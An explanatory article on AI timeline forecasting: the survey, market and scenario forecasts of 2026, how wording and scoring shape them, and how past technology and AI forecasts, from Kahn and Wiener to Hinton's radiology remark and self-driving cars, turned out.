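# Why the path of AI after 2026 is hard to predict

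## What AI forecasts predict and how far apart they are

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasts estimate when AI systems will reach particular abilities, how widely people will use them and what will change as a result. Researchers, professional forecasters, companies and governments make them because they have to settle laws, budgets and safety measures years before the effects arrive. These forecasts differ widely. In spring 2026, the median forecast from a large panel of experts was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work, would arrive in 2050. In November 2026, a small research group announced that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027. Some of the gap exists because the panel and the group were forecasting different events, and the rest reflects disagreement among people who study AI for a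 living.

### What a forecast is about

AI forecasts can have three different targets, which are capability, deployment and societal transformation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the policy research organisation RAND, and trace much of the apparent disagreement about AI to people who have different targets in mind. For example, if an AI system becomes able to prepare a company's tax return without mistakes (capability), accountants may still take years to adopt it (deployment), because regulators have to accept the returns, insurers have to cover the errors and clients have to trust the system. What then happens to accountants' pay (societal transformation) depends on prices, law and what clients do with the money they save.

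The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) covers all of them. It regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in scored tournaments, usually about politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results for April and May 2026. The median expert forecast that an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more in 2030, while the median superforecaster forecast 2028. The panel's experts expect generative AI to assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

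To measure AI's effect on society, the institute borrowed a scale from the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their broad impact. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will be at level 8 in 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, which leaves about 30% for level 7 and below. The panel therefore gives real weight both to AI mattering about as much as credit cards and to AI mattering more than agriculture.

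Capability questions are the easiest to settle, because forecasters can tie them to a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks used to compare AI systems over time. But Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and that test questions leak into companies' training data. A benchmark chosen today for a question about 2030 may no longer measure anything of interest by then.

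People use "unpredictable" for quite different situations. A single forecaster may give a wide range, several forecasters may each be fairly confident but contradict one another, or everyone may miss an outcome because nobody thought of it. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini recalls an example of the last in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025). In talks between about 2018 and 2021, Carlini treated language models as toys that might help with tasks such as translation, and never as general-purpose technologies. New evidence can narrow a wide range, and it can settle a disagreement if both sides agree on what would count. It helps much less with outcomes nobody has thought of, since forecasters can't assign them probabilities. The most a careful forecaster can do is reserve some probability for "something else".

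### Medians, intervals and scores

A forecaster whose median for an event is 2040 thinks it is as likely to happen before 2040 as after. The forecaster sees a one-in-four chance that it happens before the lower quartile and the same chance that it happens after the upper quartile. A 90% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the outcome, usually with a 5% chance on each side.

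A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely come true, and their 90% intervals contain the outcome about nine times in ten. In *AI #194*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns about how people will judge the current forecasts for 2027, pointing out that even a well-calibrated forecaster's medians will look too early about half the time. Whether or not something dramatic happens in 2027, the outcome won't show if a person who gave it a 40% chance was right, because calibration can be judged only over many forecasts.

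To score forecasts, tournaments commonly use a measure that the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather reports. Write p for the stated probability and count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is then

(p − outcome)²

and lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

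Because errors are squared, forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probabilities they believe. If one of ten events happens, a forecaster who gave each of them 10% averages (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09. One who gave each of them 0% averages 0.10, and one who gave each of them 30% averages 0.13. In general, if events happen with frequency q, a forecaster who always says p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first part is zero when p equals q. The second part is noise that skill can't remove. It is largest for events that are close to a coin toss, so comparing two forecasters is fair only if they answered the same questions.

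Scoring forecasts doesn't yet help much with the largest questions about AI, because a forecast of AGI in 2050 can't be scored until AGI arrives or 2050 passes. Sarma and colleagues call the lack of resolved forecasts one of the field's main weaknesses. Shorter-range predictions can already be checked, and *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that nearly all forecasters had expected too little progress.

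### How forecasters arrive at a date

Survey researchers ask many specialists the same question and combine the answers. Tournaments and prediction markets reward accuracy with points or money, and the resulting odds serve as the group's forecast. Trend extrapolation extends a measured curve, such as benchmark scores, into the future. Computing-power models use trends in chips, spending and the amount of calculation that goes into training AI systems to estimate when there will be enough computing power for some level of ability. Scenario writers tell a detailed story to test whether each stage could follow from the one before. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents it as the sequel to an earlier Kokotajlo scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*.

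Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, markets and computing-power models have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. They treat this agreement as stronger evidence than any one method could give. It is probably somewhat weaker than it looks, because people who answer surveys and trade in markets read the same trend charts and scenarios as everyone else. In early 2026, the central estimates from markets and computing-power models fell in the 2030s, well before those from surveys.

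### The spread in late 2026

The longest-running survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has polled researchers since 2016. Its latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026. The median respondent gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The corresponding year was 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024, so they were more than a year and a half old when published. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and received replies from about 10%. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because, according to Portfolio, those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

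LEAP's median forecast of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI will exist before 2100. The institute first asked experts how likely that was, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked for the year, assuming AGI does arrive by then, and the answers had a median of 2050 and quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Multiplying the probabilities gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the year of even odds in the late 2050s. The result is approximate because the medians come from separate answers. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier median year, 2047.

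The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is at the other end. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best humans in the world without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. Everyone in the group now thinks it will likely come in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, mainly because of a November report on how much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

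Others who read the same report changed their forecasts less. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at "under 50%" but not far under, and urges readers to plan both for upheaval that year and for the possibility that it doesn't happen. A few went further than the AI Futures Project. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking in a personal capacity, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the prediction of a government overthrow that soon an outlier, and adds that even most people who fear such outcomes expect them to be years away, not months.

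| Who answered, and when | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2042 |
| The same researchers | Machines could take over every occupation | Median 2098 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute), April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2050, quartiles 2039 and 2065 |
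| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The superhuman researcher is a narrower target than the others because it concerns one occupation, but the events in the third and last rows are much more alike. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project describes its top-expert milestone as AI that can automate all white-collar work. LEAP gives about 20% by 2039, while the AI Futures Project gives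 35–65% by the end of 2027. Some of the difference may be due to timing, because the LEAP panel answered half a year before the Anthropic report came out. No plausible adjustment for timing or wording would close the gap.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found the same split in August and September 2025 interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They accepted that AI might come to improve itself but disagreed about when. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers see unreleased systems, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also work for firms that gain from high expectations. An interview study cannot separate the two influences.

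### How wording moves the answers

The forecasts in the first two rows of the table are oddly far apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results of a 2023 AI Impacts survey, which asked 2,778 researchers nearly the same questions as in earlier years. Respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but they did not give a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable until 2116, 69 years later. The gap was even larger in the previous round. Since occupations consist of tasks, it is hard to see why it would take decades after machines outperform people at every task for the last occupation to become automatable.

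The same experts forecast human-level AI in the 2040s under one phrasing of the question and at the end of the century under another reasonable one. Sarma and colleagues, whose report was drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, suggest that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a gap if the question had been about jobs that machines have actually taken, but the published wording is "automatable", which concerns what machines could do. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers do not know why the gap is so wide, but think that differing definitions and phrasing account for part of it. In the latest round, the gap shrank to 56 years.

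Smaller changes to a question's wording also affect forecasts. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used two forms of the same question. One gave respondents a date and asked for the probability that the milestone would have arrived by then, while the other gave a probability and asked for the date. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

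Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey supplies only three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts turn these into one curve by fitting a continuous probability distribution to each person's answers and then combining the distributions. Both steps require judgement, and the combined curve can hide whether respondents are individually uncertain or disagree with each other. A survey in which every respondent spreads their probability over the whole century could have much the same combined median as one in which half are confident of 2030 and half of 2080. Readers need to see the spread of individual answers to tell the two cases apart.

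LEAP had a different problem in its first round, in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each at that time as the best match for reality. It first reported the answers as probabilities, with a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Critics objected that the question had not asked for a probability. A prediction that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The institute accepted the point and revised its report, which now presents the figure as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

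Another objection to the same question is that panelists could pick nothing slower than the "slow" scenario, in which AI handled about half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. The institute replied that "best match" covers worlds beyond either end of the scale, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. That reply is fair but partial, and it also means that people who agreed about the future could have picked different scenarios because they disagreed about the present. The later AGI question still depends on the panel's opinion, since it counts AGI as real once more than half of the panelists agree that it exists. But it asks for the probability of that event, so its 80% can be read directly as a probability.

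Company forecasts are often too loose to check. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outside safety researcher first had to define the prediction precisely enough to test, then gave it about a 6% chance under that definition. Headlines can make forecasts even less precise. The headline of Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, is "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". It describes the early end of a range, while "median 2050" describes the middle, so both can be true of the same forecast. For example, the 2023 researchers who gave even odds by 2047 also gave a 10% chance by 2027.

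### How experts describe their own uncertainty

In a March 2025 essay, Carlini described having "very wide error bars" and tried to persuade others to widen theirs. Carlini would not have been surprised if language models did most economically useful mental work better than human experts within three to five years, or if five years brought only cheaper and better versions of 2025's models. Carlini expected something in between but thought it a mistake to rule out either outcome.

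The range is so wide partly because no known law limits how far language models can improve, whereas physics explains why a taller tower or a hot-air balloon will never reach the moon. Models also kept passing the limits that critics, including Carlini, had proposed. On the other hand, people who scale up a technology many times over usually hit obstacles they did not foresee. Carlini therefore believed that some barrier to exponential growth exists, but had no idea what it is. Judging by Todd's scoring, events since then have been closer to the faster of the two futures, but that does not show where a barrier lies or rule one out.

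Many researchers in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues were also unsure whether human-level AI would turn out well or badly. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, attributes much of the uncertainty to how far AI will speed up AI research. It cites a pilot study that asked how likely it was that six years' worth of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, would happen in two years. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. If each advance makes the next one easier, decades of progress could take years, and the report describes "extreme planning challenges"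 for anyone who has to prepare for both this and slower progress. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

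## How earlier technology forecasts failed

Almost no AGI forecasts have reached their predicted dates, but many forecasts about other technologies have. Researchers have scored several collections of these older forecasts and judged between 14% and 76% of them correct. Much of that spread comes from differences in the rules for counting a forecast as correct.

### Scoring the old predictions

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel grade the list. Eight experts separately marked each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts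 from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016). About 45% of the forecasts passed, with an average mark of 2 or better. The panel gave its best marks to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and lasers, and its worst to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and cheap missile defence.

Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that, writing that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, because the book also lists "less likely" innovations with chances of roughly 17% to 83%, and they must have considered the main list more likely. Someone who gives a 90% chance to each of 100 events, of which 45 happen, has an average Brier score of (0.9 − 0.45)² + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.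 However, Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Nobody polled other experts on the same list in 1967, so we can't tell how hard the questions looked at the time.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, covered a wider range of forecasts, drawn from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. These included United Nations population projections, NASA outlooks and *The Limits to Growth*. Mullins extracted 761 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and were clear enough to assess, and determined the outcomes of 435. A forecast was a hit if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was a hit if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts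 (35%) were hits. Kahn and Wiener's book supplied 32 of the 435, and 12 of those were hits.

Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, while those based on expert judgement succeeded 16% of the time. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, so at face value the experts did worse than chance. But nearly all of the 61 expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study, which is a poor basis for judging experts in general. Success rates for trend forecasts also varied widely by source, from 20% for a United Nations report on agriculture to 68% for a NASA outlook on space, so some of their advantage may come from easier subjects. Mullins concludes that every method beat random guessing, but the test could only detect methods that were clearly worse than chance, and the experts' shortfall was too small to detect.

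It is also unclear how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. Mullins found almost no difference between forecasts for ten years ahead (34% hits) and for more than 20 years ahead (36%). Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, including Mullins, had earlier found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) that longer-range forecasts were less accurate. The 30% rule makes any decline look smaller, because it lets a 30-year forecast miss by nine years but a ten-year forecast by only three. Fye and colleagues also found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, but that quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

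Military forecasters look much better in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected 81 statements about the year 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists rated the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Their standard was easier to meet, because a technology counted once anyone in the world had tested a complete system, put it on sale or tried it in the field. Kott and Perconti also dropped vague statements and removed the forecasters' caveats. Some statements by different authors contradicted each other, such as whether electromagnetic guns would be available on aircraft, so one of the two was bound to do well.

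| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations predicted in 1967 for 2000 | Panel's average mark of 2 or better out of 5 | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts on many subjects, at least ten years ahead | The same 30% rule | 35% |
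| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts from the 1990s for 2020 | Tested, on sale or in trial use anywhere, with part marks | Average mark 0.76 |

Forecasts about computing were more accurate than other forecasts in three of the four studies. In Albright's study, about 80% of the computing and communication forecasts were correct, against 50% or less in every other field. Kott and Perconti's assessors gave forecasts about sensing, cyber and command technologies an average score of 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. Such trends help in forecasting the price of computing power, but help less in forecasting what people will do with computers.

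### What a hit rate cannot show

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed studies of past long-range forecasts and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from the studies. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000. They were wrong if they meant a single universal vaccine, but if they meant vaccines against several common diseases, those already existed. Another 1964 forecast, of a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, is true or false depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

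Whether a precise forecast counts as correct can depend on how much timing error the grader allows. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure that year was about 370, and it reached 380 around 2005. The forecast was wrong for 2000, but it would count as correct under Mullins's rule, which allows an error of more than eight years either way on a 28-year forecast.

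Old forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, so nobody can check how well calibrated they were. Muehlhauser adds that researchers usually have no simple forecasting method to compare the forecasts against, and that few of the forecasters expected to be checked. Better-designed studies cover shorter periods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts carefully worded questions about politics and economics, and their accuracy declined towards chance over about five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had assumed from popular accounts.

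All these studies grade only the predictions forecasters made, not the developments they missed. Kott and Perconti, for example, would not have marked down a 1990s forecaster for never mentioning drones. They call this a profound limitation of their method. Forecasters can also miss new uses for existing inventions, which can matter as much as the inventions themselves.

### Why simple rules often beat experts on cost

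Costs are easier to score because people record them as numbers, year after year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used such records to test a very simple forecasting method on 53 technologies, from transistors to polystyrene and Japanese beer. They treat cost as a random walk with drift. Let y be the logarithm of the cost. Each year it changes by a constant amount μ (the drift, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper) plus a random shock n:

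y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The shocks accumulate. If a shortage pushes up the cost this year, next year's change starts from the higher level, and nothing in the model pulls the cost back to its old path. To forecast the cost τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take today's cost and extend the average yearly change over the last m years. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error, measured in units of the variance of the yearly shocks, is

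(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, which more past data cannot remove. The term τ²/m comes from error in estimating the drift, so it shrinks as the record gets longer. The fraction in front accounts for having to estimate the size of the shocks.

Suppose that a technology's cost falls by about 10% a year, random shocks typically move it by about 15% a year, and there are 30 past changes to learn from. The median forecast for ten years ahead is 37% of today's cost, with roughly a two-thirds chance that the cost will be between 21% and 65%. For 20 years ahead, the median is 14% and the two-thirds range is 6% to 33%. The top of the range is about three times the bottom after ten years and six times after 20. It is fairly safe to predict that the cost will fall, but the size of the fall becomes steadily less certain further ahead.

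To test this, Farmer and Lafond fitted the rule to five yearly changes at a time in past data and forecast the years that followed, which gave them more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years. Once they allowed for shocks that tend to persist from one year to the next, errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the theory implies. They could therefore use the errors on many technologies to estimate the likely error for one. They estimated a chance of about 5% that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. However, they had dropped 13 technologies without a clear record of improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. The results apply to technologies that are already getting cheaper, and a new technology may not become one of them.

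Experts have forecast energy costs that were too low and others that were too high. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of American nuclear costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Experts were too cautious about solar power, and concern for their reputations, which doesn't affect a formula, may be one reason. An energy researcher told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though solar had already achieved it.

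Meng, Way and colleagues made the most direct comparison of expert and model forecasts in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), which checked earlier forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges captured the actual costs better than the experts' did, and their medians were closer. But both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, probably because government policies and market forces had changed the energy sector in ways that past data did not reflect. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, despite their worse record.

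The choice of formula seems to matter less. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, performed best. Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was close behind.

All of these formulas need past data to extend. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* notes that experts are often the only source for a technology too new to have any. Even then, it may be better to ask them about something other than cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customisation they need, and analysts then look up how quickly costs fell for similar technologies. When its developers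 tested the method on solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. AGI forecasters have the same problem as forecasters of a new technology, since there is no series of past arrivals to extend.

### AI predictions from 1958 to 2013

In 1958, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion if the rules allowed it to compete, would prove an important new mathematical theorem and would write music that critics valued. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. In 1996, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Psychologists never adopted programs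 as their usual form of theory. In 1965, Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. More than 60 years later, forecasters still disagree about when that will happen.

Simon and Newell had written programs that proved theorems in logic, so they had some reason for optimism. But they wrongly expected methods that solved small puzzles to work on large ones. Many early programs searched through possible moves, and the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. The mathematician James Lighthill made this "combinatorial explosion" a central criticism of the field in a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council. Britain then withdrew most of its support for AI research outside a few universities, and American military funders cut back during the same decade. Lighthill was right that the methods of the day would not scale up, but his report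 was a poor guide to what later methods and much faster computers would do.

Simon's optimism was not typical even then. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from about the time of the Lighthill report. Only 18% expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 25% chose more than 50 years. The printed percentages add up to 62%, so the poll is a rough guide at best. In 2006, participants at a conference marking 50 years of AI research were asked how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 41% said more than 50 years and another 41% said never.

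These polls don't fit well with the joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away, but the joke has some support. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 published predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead. A date that close attracts attention, but the predictor will probably have retired before anyone can check it. Müller and Bostrom likewise write that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so".

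The dispute is partly about who makes such predictions. People who expect AI in 150 years, or never, have less reason to publish a date, so a collection of published dates leaves many of them out. Surveys can include these people, and survey answers have changed over time. Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 had a median of 2040 for machines that could do most human professions, about 27 years ahead. The AI Impacts median for a harder milestone fell from 45 years ahead in 2016 to 18 in December 2024. The distance would not have shrunk like that if researchers said "20 years" whenever anyone asked. Another well-known finding by Armstrong and Sotala was that experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, but AI Impacts traced it to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

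### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that these networks would do better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten.

The prediction about reading images came true early for some tasks. In 2017, Stanford researchers reported that their CheXNet system beat the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. By the mid-2020s, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised hundreds of AI products for radiology. Yet hospitals hired more radiologists. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more than in 2016. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists reported a shortfall of about 30% in 2023.

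One reason AI did not replace radiologists as forecast is that a good result in one hospital did not guarantee a good result in the next. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues tested pneumonia detectors on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, and performance fell significantly in three of five comparisons. Radiologists also do much more than read images. A time study at three Vancouver hospitals found that they spent only a little over a third of their working day reading images, and the rest on tasks such as consulting other doctors, supervising scans and performing procedures. Insurers and regulators also wanted a doctor to be responsible for missed tumours. Patients had more scans too, so there were more images to read.

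In 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that his 2016 remark had been too broad, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about timing but not direction. In 2026, many hospitals and screening programmes use AI alongside radiologists, and hospitals still train and recruit radiologists. An American who entered medical school in 2016 could have finished basic radiology training in about 2025, so following the original advice to stop training radiologists would have cut the supply of new specialists during a shortage.

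### The self-driving car promises

Car and technology companies promised self-driving cars by specific dates. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people could experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2016, Ford announced that it would mass-produce a car with no steering wheel for taxi fleets in 2021, and the president of Lyft expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years. Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

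None of this happened on time. Ford's chief executive admitted in 2019 that the company had overestimated how soon self-driving cars would arrive, and in 2022 Ford shut down its venture to develop them. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024. A year earlier, one of them had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California had suspended Cruise's permit.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless ride service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, and in 2026 it sells driverless rides in several American cities. Anyone who concluded in 2022 that the cars would never work was also wrong. But Waymo has to prepare its service for each new area, and a car that can take its owner anywhere in any weather is still not on sale.

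Self-driving cars could handle ordinary traffic years before they could handle almost every situation. A demonstration shows a system coping with common situations, but a company that removes the driver also has to deal with rare ones, such as a police officer waving traffic the wrong way, and it meets few of them in each thousand miles of testing. People also tolerate accidents less when machines cause them, so one serious crash can halt a whole fleet. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was more careful than the companies. On 1 January 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that run to 2050. *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019) presents his first round of marking beside the original text, and he planned to repeat the exercise every year.

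### Four causes of error

Forecasters often predicted the right capability but the wrong date. Simon and Newell were right about chess and theorems, but their date was almost three decades too early. Brin was right that the public would ride in driverless cars, but the first open service arrived three years later than he predicted and covered only one small area. Fye and colleagues found the same pattern in experts' forecasts generally. Such a forecast can still help someone decide whether a technology deserves attention, but it can ruin a company that times a new factory to the predicted date.

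Other forecasts failed because of obstacles that forecasters had not anticipated, such as the combinatorial explosion in early AI or legal responsibility in radiology. Forecasts can also fail because of unforeseen help. Government support for clean energy helped make solar power cheaper than experts and models had predicted, so forecasters who add time for unforeseen obstacles should also allow for unforeseen help.

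Extending the wrong quantity is a harder mistake to notice, because the trend itself may be sound. The economist John Kay argues that someone in 1966 who extended the historical pace of change in transport, materials and medicine would have expected far more progress than occurred. The Hudson Institute made its forecasts this way, and electronics was the only large area in which the method would have predicted too little. Hinton extended the trend in the accuracy of image reading and drew a conclusion about the number of radiologists, which also depends on how many scans patients have and what other work radiologists do.

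Finally, forecasters give ranges that are too narrow. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past expert forecasts often find serious overconfidence, with actual values falling outside the stated ranges too often. Hinton's range of "five years, or possibly ten" was too narrow, and Kahn and Wiener were overconfident in being nearly certain about 100 innovations at once. Wider ranges would have improved the forecasts for chess and driverless taxis, but they would not have fixed the advice about radiologists, because a hospital that knew exactly when image reading would improve still would not have known how many doctors it needed.

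## How AI forecasts made since 2021 turned out

Since 2021, several groups have asked forecasters precise questions about AI, with deadlines a few months or years away, and recorded their probabilities. These forecasts are easier to judge than older ones because graders can tell what happened and can compare the forecasters with a simple rule, such as extending a trend. Most of the questions are about numbers such as test scores and revenue. Forecasters usually underestimated how fast test scores would rise, while their forecasts on other measures were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

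### Benchmark contests from 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, the research group of Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt launched a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, the best system scored 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the best score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, they expected 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters came close on video recognition and slightly overestimated how well image classifiers would handle deliberately altered pictures.

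The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average payout was only about $20 per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% by then, and the score reached that level four years early. The record MATH result came out on the day of the 2022 deadline, so the contest's MATH forecast would have looked much better if the deadline had been a day earlier.

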